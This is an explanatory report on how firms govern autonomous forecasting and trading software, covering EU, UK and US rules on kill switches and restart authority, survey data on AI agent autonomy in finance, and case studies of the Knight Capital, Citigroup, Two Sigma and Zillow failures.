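# Human Override and Cost Control for Autonomous Forecasting and Trading Software Inside Firms

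## What is autonomous forecasting and trading software, and where do firms use it?

Autonomous forecasting and trading software predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's demand or the next hour's price, and buys or sells based on that prediction with little or no human involvement. Retailers use it to reorder stock, electricity suppliers to buy power, and banks and investment funds to trade shares, bonds and currencies. It usually combines a forecasting program with a trading algorithm. The forecasting program only makes predictions, which people or other programs act on. The trading algorithm decides at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. Both may be conventional programs that follow fixed rules or a statistical model. Firms may also increasingly give part of the work to an AI agent, which is software built on a language model (the technology behind chatbots)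 that plans and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal.

### One decision, from data to position

This example and its figures are invented. An electricity supplier in the EU sells power to homes and small businesses at a fixed price and buys it on an exchange for about €80 per megawatt-hour (MWh). On a weekday morning, its forecasting software uses the latest meter data, the weather forecast and the calendar to predict that customers will use 500 MWh between six and seven that evening. The supplier bought 440 MWh for that hour in the previous day's auction, so it still needs 60 MWh. Its trading algorithm splits the remaining 60 MWh into six equal orders, spaces them over the afternoon, and gives each a limit of €82 per MWh, the most the supplier will pay.

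Each time a seller takes one of these orders, the supplier's position changes. A position is what the firm currently owns or owes in a market, and can therefore gain or lose money on. In the morning the supplier is 60 MWh short. After three orders it is 30 MWh short, and if the price then rose by €20 per MWh, closing the gap would cost an extra €600. The grid operator supplies whatever is still missing at six o'clock, at a price the supplier does not choose.

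A person can step in at several points along this chain. An engineer can disconnect a faulty weather feed before the forecast uses it. A trader who knows that a large bakery has closed for the day can cut the forecast from 500 to 480 MWh, and the algorithm will then buy 40 MWh instead of 60. She can also change the price limit on an order, or refuse to send it. Changing the forecast or the order is an override, in which a person replaces one output of the software while it keeps running. Once a seller has taken the order, the trade stands, and the trader can only offset it by making an opposite trade.

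An override is not enough for some faults. Suppose that at three o'clock a meter feed slips a decimal place and the forecast jumps to 5,000 MWh. Correcting the number by hand helps only until the next bad reading arrives, so the trader stops the algorithm altogether. Orders already waiting at the exchange may remain there after the algorithm stops, so she also needs a kill switch, which immediately cancels any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders (EU law calls this "kill functionality").

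Neither step changes what the supplier has already bought. If the algorithm bought 200 MWh before she reached the switch, the supplier now holds 640 MWh for customers who will use 500. To flatten the surplus, or sell all of it, she has to accept the market price for 140 MWh. At €70 per MWh, the supplier loses €1,400.

### A scale of autonomy

The same supplier could run the same forecast with very different amounts of human involvement. Four levels cover most arrangements.

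| Level | What the software does | What people do | At the invented supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Shows a prediction or a warning | Decide whether to trade, and on what terms | The screen shows 500 MWh; the trader works out and types the orders |
| Proposes | Drafts complete orders | Approve, change or reject each one | Six orders wait for a click |
| Acts under supervision | Sends orders within limits | Set the limits, watch, and step in | The algorithm buys up to 100 MWh unaided; anything larger waits for the trader |
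| Acts alone | Sends orders and adjusts its own plan | Look at the results afterwards | The trader reads a report the next morning |

A firm can use several levels of autonomy at once, for instance by letting the software make small purchases alone but only propose large ones. The level has little to do with how advanced the technology is. A stock-reordering rule from the 1990s may act alone, while a far more capable language model may only write market summaries for a trader. *AI in Trading* (2026), from the Financial Markets Standards Board, a body run by firms in the wholesale markets, makes a similar point. It reports that the board's members attribute the risk of AI in trading to the scope and complexity of the task, not to the technique.

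### What counts as algorithmic trading

European securities supervisors classify trading as algorithmic one level below the point on this scale where software acts without anyone pressing a button. MiFID II, the EU's main law on trading in financial instruments such as shares, bonds and derivatives, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, with limited or no human intervention. Under the European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026), trading is algorithmic if a program determines any one of these parameters, which include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission.

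That holds even if a trader must authorise every order before it leaves the firm. ESMA expected firms to object, and they have some grounds, because the law refers to "limited or no human intervention" and a person who can reject each order is arguably intervening a good deal. ESMA answers that the algorithm has still determined the price or the quantity. It also notes that the law exempts systems that process orders without determining any trading parameter, and concludes that human involvement takes a system out of the definition only if people determine all the parameters themselves. This reasoning also fits the purpose of the rules, because a wrong quantity does the same damage in the market whether or not a trader approved it.

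A program that only tells a trader about an opportunity falls outside the definition, as long as no algorithm then handles the execution. If the supplier's trader decided on her own to buy 60 MWh and a program split the purchase into six slices, this would be algorithmic trading under ESMA's approach, because its list of examples includes slicing a large order. A router that only picks the exchange for an order also falls outside the definition, unlike a "smart" router that alters other features of the order too.

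A case between informing and proposing is harder to classify. Suppose the trader copies the software's 60 MWh into the order form every day without thinking about it. She formally determines the quantity, but in practice it comes from the forecast, and ESMA's examples do not make clear which counts. A cautious firm would treat this as algorithmic trading. Few professional traders would lose much by doing so if, as ESMA says, trading without computer algorithms is now the exception.

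The briefing is not binding. ESMA wrote it to align national supervisors, and a court could read the statute differently. But a firm that relied on the click to stay outside the rules would be taking a risk, because ESMA coordinates the firm's supervisors and has stated the opposite view.

### Which rules reach which firm

RTS 6, the EU regulation (2017/589) on how firms must organise algorithmic trading, applies to investment firms, and the UK has kept it in its own law. Article 17 of MiFID II, which RTS 6 supplements, also applies to some exchange members that need no investment licence, such as an energy company that trades power derivatives on its own account as a sideline. The invented supplier would be covered if it joined a derivatives exchange on those terms. Its everyday purchases of power for delivery are not financial instruments, so they fall under REMIT, the EU regulation against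 abuse in wholesale energy markets. Since May 2024, Article 5a of REMIT has required firms that trade energy algorithmically to keep effective risk controls and to notify their national regulator and ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. REMIT defines algorithmic trading in nearly the same words as MiFID II, so ESMA's reading is a useful guide for the supplier, though ESMA does not supervise power purchases. In the United States, the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission) requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange, or let customers use their access, to control the risks of the orders that pass through. A retailer whose software forecasts sales and reorders stock faces no special regime of this kind.

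ESMA holds an investment firm fully responsible for the third-party algorithms it uses. If an investment firm trades entirely by hand, RTS 6 does not apply directly, but ESMA still expects checks that keep erroneous orders from reaching an exchange. The EU's AI Act adds little for now because it does not class AI-based algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, though the list of high-risk uses comes up for review every year.

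### How far use had gone by late 2026

Conventional trading algorithms are used throughout finance. By 2026, financial firms were quickly adopting AI agents but had scarcely begun to use them for trading. Headline figures about "AI in finance" often don't separate these agents from conventional algorithms.

In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52% of industry respondents were adopting agentic AI, with 29% still running pilots and 23% further along. The industry sample comprised 203 fintechs, of which 57% were adopting it, and 149 traditional institutions, of which 45% were. The most common uses of AI were process automation (79%), data visualisation and software engineering (75% each), and customer support (74%), none of which is trading.

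A newer survey asked directly how much freedom firms give their agents. The UK's central bank and its financial conduct regulator, the FCA, published it on 26 October 2026 as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The technology news site DIGIT set out the results in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Among the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents. The regulators sorted the deployments by autonomy, on a scale close to the one above, and a firm could report more than one kind:

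| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

No more than 9% of respondents expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) relays the caution that these figures do not represent the whole sector, and that the rise in general AI use from 75% of respondents in 2024 to 86% should be read with care because the mix of firms and the questions changed. Even with these caveats, the gap between 80% and 2% does not look like an accident of sampling.

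Trading firms themselves describe similar restraint. According to FMSB, AI in trading systems is mostly a module that feeds a larger program. One of its examples is an algorithm that buys or sells a large block at close to the day's average price, weighted by volume. AI models forecast prices and volumes through the day, while ordinary code splits the block, schedules the pieces and sends them. Separate limits on price and order size, which do not rely on AI, apply before orders reach the market. FMSB found no market-facing AI running with full autonomy, and understood that generative AI, which includes language models, was not used in direct trading. Its evidence comes from discussions among its own members, who have an interest in showing that existing controls suffice. But outside surveys also suggest that AI's role is limited. Barclays polled 410 credit investors in 2026, and Bloomberg's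 *AI Isn’t Replacing Credit Hedge Fund Traders Yet, Barclays Says* reports that AI played only a limited role in trading and execution for 77% of hedge funds, 84% of long-only managers (funds that do not bet on falling prices) and 88% of asset owners such as pension funds.

Firms were still limiting AI's autonomy at the end of November. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) covers a survey in which nearly half of capital-markets firms had generative AI in production, but autonomy lagged behind. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), human traders said the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would keep them in work for a while. Traders have a stake in that prediction, but their employers were acting on a similar view. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater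 did not allow AI to decide trades by itself, according to a *Financial Times* report of 13 November relayed in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

The consultancy EY surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. Its *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports that 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, and about 21% let them initiate financial transactions. These transactions could include paying invoices as well as placing trades, and EY sells advice on governing AI, so the figures are a rough indication at best. They still suggest that companies outside finance, which face no special rules for such software, may be delegating at least as readily as banks do. Only 65% of the organisations surveyed said they could halt an agent immediately or revoke its access.

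## What has gone wrong when such software ran without a working check?

Faulty trading software, or a faulty instruction to working software, can cost a firm tens or hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone stops it. This happened between 2012 and 2023 at the US broker Knight Capital, Citigroup's London trading arm, the US investment manager Two Sigma and the US property website Zillow. All four relied on conventional algorithms or statistical models rather than AI agents.

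Regulators investigated the first three firms and published their findings. All three settled, Knight without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested these accounts. Times and order counts are hard to dispute, but regulators judge with hindsight which control would have prevented a loss. The evidence on Zillow is weaker, consisting mainly of the company's own statements and the allegations of an investor who is suing it.

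### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split large orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began with a feature of SMARS called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the original order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything activated it.

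In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace an old feature, Power Peg, and reused the yes-or-no flag that had once activated it. Setting the flag to "yes" sent an order to the new programme on servers with the new code, but started Power Peg on servers with the old code. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

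From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who had followed up the first one would have had almost an hour and a half to find the server with the old code before the market opened at 9:30.

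When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending small orders rapidly, regardless of how many shares it had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, the defective code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. At the invented electricity supplier, the same fault would make the software keep buying 10 MWh at a time after it had bought the 60 MWh ordered.

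At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to customer orders. The account had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. The firm's risk screen did not display the limits or raise alerts, and under the heavy volume it lagged and showed inaccurate figures. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

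Meanwhile, the technology team looked for the fault with SMARS still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Undoing the latest change is a common first response to a failure, but here it made things worse because those servers still held Power Peg, and incoming orders now activated it there too.

When Knight stopped the orders, it owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Its trading also disturbed the market. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the volume.

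The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the losses. A procedure for acting on the emails, or a new test of Power Peg in 2005, could also have averted them. These steps would have caught this particular mistake, but Knight also lacked two broader checks that would have limited the damage whatever its cause. It did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, which would have made the fault easy to recognise, since SMARS received 212 orders and sent out millions. It also had no firm-wide capital limit that automatically blocked further orders, although one of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

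Knight had also passed up an earlier chance to look for such gaps. In October 2011 one of its desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate live price quotes, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, and it did not give technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

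Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013). The payment was less than 3% of Knight's trading loss.

### Citigroup, May 2022

Citigroup's London arm had far more controls than Knight, and on 2 May 2022 they stopped most of a much larger error, but the part that got through cost the bank $48 million. Two regulators reconstructed that morning in parallel. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) covers market conduct. The other *Final Notice* (2024) is from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large financial firms.

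On a public holiday in the UK, a Citigroup trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's order to sell futures on a world share index. The tool that usually helped to build such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the trade by hand at 08:54. The form had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the second. Each unit was worth roughly $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

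One field on the screen normally showed the true value, but its data feed was down that morning and the system substituted a price of minus one. The field displayed minus 58 million, which was the figure the trader expected apart from the sign. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

At 08:56 a single pop-up window presented 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most came from soft blocks, which a trader may dismiss, and the rest from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override alone. One soft block should have warned that the whole basket exceeded $100 million, but it lacked market data and showed only a message that the value could not be found. The Prudential Regulation Authority noted that this message was at the bottom of the list. The trader overrode the soft warnings without reading them all, then clicked "OK" in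 a last window that showed the remaining total of about $196 billion.

The orders went to CitiSmart, Citigroup's execution system. It used an algorithm that spreads sales over the day in line with normal trading volume, so the full amount did not reach the market at once. Several controls removed orders along the way:

| Stage | Orders left | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
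| After the hard blocks at order entry | 291 | $196 billion |
| After CitiSmart rejected some orders on arrival | 284 | $189 billion |
| After CitiSmart suspended others during trading | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trader cancelled the rest of the order at 09:10:30, about 14 minutes after the algorithm started. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, around 0.3% of the mistaken basket but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

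The monitoring staff did not stop the orders. The desk that normally monitored them was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48. The covering desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and escalated none of them. As the market fell, its staff called other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why. A separate risk team's system filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the incident at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, and followed up four hours later when nobody answered. The trader found the mistake at 09:07 after looking at a risk report that should have shown a position of about $1 billion in the opposite direction. It then took several attempts to cancel the orders.

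The main missing check was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, but the bank had not extended it to London. The FCA concluded that this block would have cancelled the entire order. This seems right, since the New York limit was $4 billion and the basket was more than a hundred times larger. Citigroup introduced the same limit in London 11 days after the incident. That limit alone would still let through a basket 60 times larger than the trader intended, so the bank's other changes also mattered, including cutting the hard limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million.

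A control can also become less effective when nobody reviews its setting. CitiSmart suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% and did not review it again until after the incident. At 5%, CitiSmart would have suspended more orders.

The Prudential Regulation Authority considered the failures especially serious because Citigroup had received many warnings. An internal audit in August 2020 found that managers did not monitor traders' overrides of soft blocks in the system used on 2 May. The regulator had criticised the firm's controls in successive annual reviews, and in August 2020 it wrote to firms generally about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades.

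In May 2021 Citigroup had a runaway order that resembled Knight's. An exchange noticed at 14:27 that the bank was sending about 600 orders a second for one share. Technology staff got the trading desk's approval and cancelled the order by 14:45, after it had generated 1,066,493 smaller orders. Months earlier, staff had switched off a check that another system already performed, and a software bug had disabled the control against duplicate orders along with it. The bank's monitoring relied on notifications from that control, so it showed nothing wrong.

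In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27.77 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.88 million. The fines totalled about £61.65 million after a 30% discount for settling, which was more than the trading loss.

### Two Sigma, 2019 to 2023

Knight and Citigroup both sent orders that were plainly wrong within minutes. Two Sigma uses statistical models to predict how shares and other securities will perform, and trades on the predictions for its clients. In its case, a model changed, and each resulting order could still look normal.

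In January 2025 a pair of Two Sigma companies settled with the SEC. The SEC found that employees had recognised weaknesses in some investment models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. Modellers could change some settings of an approved model without further approval. Two Sigma also failed to supervise an employee who used this access to change more than a dozen models.

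The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (September 2025) identifies the employee as Jian Wu. The SEC alleges that he manipulated at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023, and that he told Two Sigma they produced original forecasts when his changes made them largely copy the forecasts of the firm's other models. A firm that combines many models has reason to buy more of a share when several independent ones agree. If one model copies another, the firm counts the same forecast twice and takes a larger position than it intended. According to the complaint, clients' funds bought and sold securities in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that departed from Two Sigma's strategies.

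Prosecutors allege that Wu also tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and that the deception helped bring him about $23 million in pay for one year (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, 2025). When the firm uncovered the scheme, he allegedly made more unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones, which would mean he could still alter the models. Two Sigma dismissed him in 2024. Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges in September 2025, and no court had ruled on them.

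The case against the firm does not depend on proving the criminal charges. The two companies paid penalties of $45 million each, and Two Sigma repaid clients $165 million for the harm to their accounts. The firm lacked change control, which requires a second person to approve any change to a live model. Limits on the size or price of single orders would probably not have caught the problem, because a copied forecast can produce orders that are each ordinary in size and price.

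### Zillow Offers, 2021

Two Sigma's managers did not know about the changes to its models, but an investor suing Zillow alleges that Zillow's managers told staff to depart from the algorithm. Zillow began buying houses in 2018 under the name Zillow Offers. It made owners cash offers, renovated the houses it bought and tried to resell them at a profit, so the business depended on forecasting what a house would sell for some months later.

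In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, as Michigan Public (2021) reported. GeekWire reported that Zillow held 9,790 homes at the end of September, up from 3,142 three months earlier. On 18 October Zillow confirmed it would make no new purchases for the rest of the year, and blamed a renovation backlog and a shortage of capacity. On 2 November it announced it would close its home-buying business and cut a quarter of its workforce.

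Zillow Group (2021) wrote down its stock of homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast a further $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought. Zillow had paused new offers in October, but it presumably had to complete purchases it had already agreed to.

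Zillow's final losses depend on the measure. Zillow Group later reported an adjusted 2021 loss of $650 million in its homes segment, excluding interest and some other costs. The Real Deal's *Zillow reports $880M loss on failed home flipping business* (2022) gives a total of $880 million and an average loss of about $25,000 on each home sold, before interest.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the company's failed forecasts, saying that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". Investors who sued Zillow gave a different account, which a federal judge summarised in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. According to their complaint, Zillow had fallen behind rival home buyers by early 2021 and started "Project Ketchup" to catch up. Until then, its offers had combined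 an algorithm's price with the judgement of pricing analysts. Managers then added systematic "overlays" that raised the algorithm's price by as much as 7%. Purchases more than doubled in one quarter, and Zillow publicly credited better pricing models and strong demand. The complaint also alleges that Zillow cut contractors' rates, which led some to refuse work and left Zillow with houses it could not sell.

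The court has not decided whether these allegations are true. When it allowed most of the case to proceed, it held that statements about the algorithms were potentially misleading because people were allegedly adjusting the prices, according to the law firm Shearman's summary, *Western District Of Washington Largely Declines To Dismiss Putative Class Action*. Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Investor Class Survives Appeal in Suit Over Home-Flipping* (2025) reports that an appeals court then let the investors continue as a group. Zillow asked the Supreme Court in June 2026 to review that decision, but its petition concerns the standard for group lawsuits, not the allegations (Real Estate News, 2026).

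A rough calculation suggests the overlays could have mattered a great deal. In November 2021 Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each. A 7% overlay at that price would be $28,000, slightly more than the average loss per home. But 7% was the alleged maximum, and the judge's summary does not give the typical overlay. Managers may have had good reason to raise some offers, since competitors were buying more homes. Forecasting errors and overlays could both have contributed to the losses, and the available evidence is not enough to separate their effects.

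The missing check is also harder to identify here than in the other cases, because no regulator's findings describe Zillow's internal limits. Judging from the figures, it seems to have been a cap on unsold homes that would have tightened as renovations fell behind or resale prices missed the forecasts. Such a cap would have slowed purchases whether the algorithm or its managers had set the prices too high.

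The stopping times in the table run from the first unwanted trades to when the firm stopped them. The Two Sigma dates are SEC allegations, and the Zillow period starts with the quarter in which the company reported overpaying.

| Case | Main missing check | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Comparison of orders sent with orders received, and a firm-wide limit that blocked further orders | About 45 minutes |
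| Citigroup | Hard block on the total value of a basket | About 14 minutes |
| Two Sigma | Second approval for changes to live models | About 21 months |
| Zillow Offers | Probably a cap on unsold homes tied to forecast errors and renovation capacity | About three and a half months, until the pause on new purchases |

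## Who in the firm may stop the software, and who may restart it?

When Knight's order router went wrong in August 2012, its technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the fault while the router kept trading. A firm can avoid this by deciding in advance who may stop the software and who may restart it. EU rules require investment firms to be able to stop their trading algorithms, but mostly let each firm decide who may do so. A common argument is that many people should be able to stop the software and few should be able to restart it. This argument is strong when a runaway algorithm could do serious damage, but weaker when other limits already keep losses small.

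### What each candidate knows, wants and can reach

The trader in charge of an algorithm knows best what it should be doing. At the invented electricity supplier, she knows that 60 MWh is a normal purchase for a weekday evening and that 4,500 MWh is absurd, and she can reach the controls in seconds. But she also has a stake in the trades, because a stop may cost her part of a bonus or expose her own mistake. A personal stake does not always delay a stop. Citigroup's trader cancelled the mistaken basket about three minutes after noticing it, and most of the delay came before the trader noticed.

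The risk department, which measures and limits the firm's possible losses, sees positions across all desks and earns nothing from individual trades. It knows less about each strategy, so it may mistake an unusual but sensible purchase for a fault. It also depends on alerts, and at Citigroup a filter hid most alerts about suspended orders.

Compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the law, can recognise trading that a regulator might regard as manipulation, but they rarely watch the market minute by minute. Lost profits affect them little, so they may be quick to stop an algorithm that looks suspicious but is harmless.

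Technology staff often see a fault first, in error messages and server logs, and they can cut the software's connection even when its own controls do not respond. But they usually cannot tell whether a large order is a mistake, and they tend to want to repair a system while it runs. At Knight, an attempt to do this activated the fault on seven more servers.

An executive, such as the chief operating officer, can overrule every department and settle a dispute between the trader and the risk function, but may be hard to find in time. Knight Capital was losing roughly $10 million a minute, so a ten-minute search for an executive would have cost it about $100 million. The board cannot act that quickly, so its job is to decide beforehand who holds which powers and how much the firm is willing to lose.

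### What RTS 6 requires

RTS 6 (the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2017) requires a firm to have a kill switch (Article 12) and a written policy on using it (Article 14), but does not specify who holds the switch. The policy is part of the emergency arrangements that the firm must review and test every year.

Other articles limit the firm's choice. Article 1 requires clear lines of accountability, including procedures for approving algorithms and for solving problems found through monitoring. Staff must also be able to get instructions and carry them out quickly. At the supplier, a trader who sees a 5,000 MWh forecast at three o'clock should already know whether she may stop the algorithm herself or whom to call. Article 1 also requires the firm to separate trading desks from supporting functions such as risk control and compliance, so that nobody can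 conceal unauthorised trading. If one person traded, monitored the trades and approved restarts, she could stop the software, change it and start it again without anyone else knowing.

Under Article 2, compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. They must also have either direct access to the kill switch or contact "at all times" with the people who hold it. A firm can therefore comply without giving compliance staff a switch, as long as they can always reach someone who has one. This is hard for a firm that trades at night, because a single holder cannot always be available.

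Article 3 requires risk and compliance staff to have the skills to follow up automatic alerts and enough authority to challenge the people who run the algorithms if trading becomes disorderly or raises suspicions of market abuse. Authority to challenge does not include authority to stop, so an algorithm could go on buying while the trader argued back. Article 16 requires both the trader and an independent risk function to monitor algorithmic trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds, and the monitoring staff must start remedial action where necessary. Risk staff can hardly do that if they need the trader's agreement, so a firm would be wise to let them stop the algorithm themselves.

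ESMA does not regard the head of a trading desk as independent of the desk's traders, and it does not think an IT department has the powers and procedures to challenge a trader independently. A firm with only traders and engineers watching its algorithms would therefore lack independent oversight by ESMA's standard, even if the engineers were skilled.

RTS 6 specifies who may restart the software in only one case. Article 15(3) requires a limit on how many times an algorithmic strategy can repeat. When a strategy reaches that limit, the trading system switches off automatically and stays off until a designated member of staff re-enables it. The article does not prevent the firm from designating the trader, but ESMA treats this limit as a hard block, so a trader should not be able to override it alone. Re-enabling the system is not quite the same as overriding the block, but a trader who could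 switch it back on every time would have much the same power.

The software may also have changed before a restart, for example if the supplier's engineers rewrote the part that reads meter data. If RTS 6 applied, Article 11 would require a person designated by senior management to review any material change first, and Article 5 would require a designated person to authorise a substantial update. A restart after a repair can therefore need more approval than one after a false alarm.

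### Personal accountability in the United States and the UK

The US Market Access Rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), mainly governs what a broker may leave to outsiders. It puts the required risk controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explain that only the broker may adjust these controls during the trading day, and that it may not hand that power even to an affiliated broker. The one exception is for some checks on regulatory requirements. A broker may assign these by written contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker and has better access to the end customer's information, but the first broker remains responsible.

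A broker may use risk tools from an exchange or a vendor, as long as it checks them properly and keeps control of them. FINRA, which regulates US brokers, reports in *Market Access Rule* that some firms have failed to do this, letting an exchange or other trading system set their financial limits unilaterally.

The US rule does not say which employee may stop an algorithm, but it requires the broker's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls comply with the rule and that the firm has reviewed them. The nearest equivalent in RTS 6 is the requirement that senior management approve a yearly validation report, but RTS 6 does not specify which senior manager must do so.

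The UK holds individuals responsible more directly. Its Senior Managers and Certification Regime has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas he or she is responsible for. When the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can act against the manager personally if it shows that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

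This regime gives a particular executive a strong reason to decide in advance who may use the kill switch each day, though it does not specify who that should be. An executive who had never drawn up a rota or written policy would struggle to show that he had taken reasonable steps. The threat of personal penalties may also make executives overcautious about restarting, because a slow restart is easier to defend than a hasty one.

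*When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion piece on the CFA Institute's website, argues that when software trades by itself, accountability shifts from the individual trade to the design of the system, which becomes the important decision. That design includes the system's limits and the rules for calling in a person. The article also cites a 2025 FCA review that found unclear accountability among algorithmic trading firms.

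The argument works well for risks that build up slowly, where no single trade breaks a limit and the person who set the limits is the right one to ask. It applies less well to a sudden fault, when the firm needs a particular person to act within a minute. A firm therefore has to name both an owner of the limits and someone on duty.

### Brokers, exchanges and software vendors

Outsiders can also stop a firm's trading, sometimes against its wishes. Many firms reach an exchange through a broker, sending orders under the broker's trading code. RTS 6 requires the broker to apply its own controls to those orders, separate from the client's, and gives the broker the sole right to change the settings of those controls. The broker must be able to stop the client's orders, and to suspend or withdraw the service if it is not satisfied that continued access is consistent with orderly trading. If the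 invented supplier traded power derivatives through a broker, the broker could cut it off even if the supplier's own staff thought everything was normal.

A clearing firm, which stands behind its clients' trades at the clearing house, has less direct control. RTS 6 requires it to set limits on clients' positions and monitor them as close to real time as possible. It can respond to a breach by demanding more collateral.

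Exchanges can cancel orders themselves. The companion EU regulation for trading venues (2017/584) requires them to be able to suspend a member's access and to cancel its unexecuted orders, either after a suspension or when the member cannot delete them itself and asks the exchange to. An exchange may notice a fault before the firm does, as one did with Citigroup's runaway order a year before the mistaken basket. Article 16 of RTS 6 therefore requires that exchanges, brokers and regulators be able to reach a firm's monitoring staff at all times. The firm must test its contact procedures, including those for emergencies outside trading hours. At an exchange for physical electricity, like the one the supplier uses, the authority to cancel orders depends largely on the exchange's own rulebook.

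ESMA is strictest about software vendors. It expects an outsourcing contract to give the firm an "unconditional capacity to monitor, suspend, or terminate algorithmic trading", without needing the vendor's consent or help. ESMA accepts that a firm may lack direct control of a vendor's system and can meet some technical requirements through the vendor's contractual promises. But the word "unconditional" suggests that such promises are not enough when it comes to stopping the software. In practice, the firm needs a way to stop trading from its own side of the connection, such as blocking orders at its own gateway or revoking the credentials the vendor's software uses to log in. If the vendor's servers send orders straight to the exchange, the firm needs an arrangement with the exchange or broker instead.

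A vendor may also switch the software off when the firm wants it to run. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* discusses whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should have the final say when AI is part of business software, and notes that a shutdown could disrupt services that depend on it. Two members of the US Congress introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. If such a developer halted the model behind the supplier's purchasing agent, the supplier would have to buy power another way that afternoon. A contract can require the vendor to give notice of planned shutdowns, but it cannot help much in an emergency.

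### Companies that RTS 6 does not cover

The supplier's power purchases fall under REMIT instead. Better Regulation's *Article 5a Algorithmic trading* (2024) places the duty to keep risk controls on the company and does not give any particular role the power to stop the software. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Are you ready for REMIT II?*, Article 5a is modelled on the MiFID II provision that RTS 6 supplements, though with important differences. The supplier can reasonably use RTS 6 as a template but is not bound by it.

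A retailer whose software reorders stock has no such template in its own sector, so it has to rely on ordinary company arrangements. Directors are responsible for how the company is run, and most sizeable companies already have a schedule of who may commit them to how much spending. The company can also use that schedule to decide who may restart the software, provided it counts everything the software could spend before a person next checks it.

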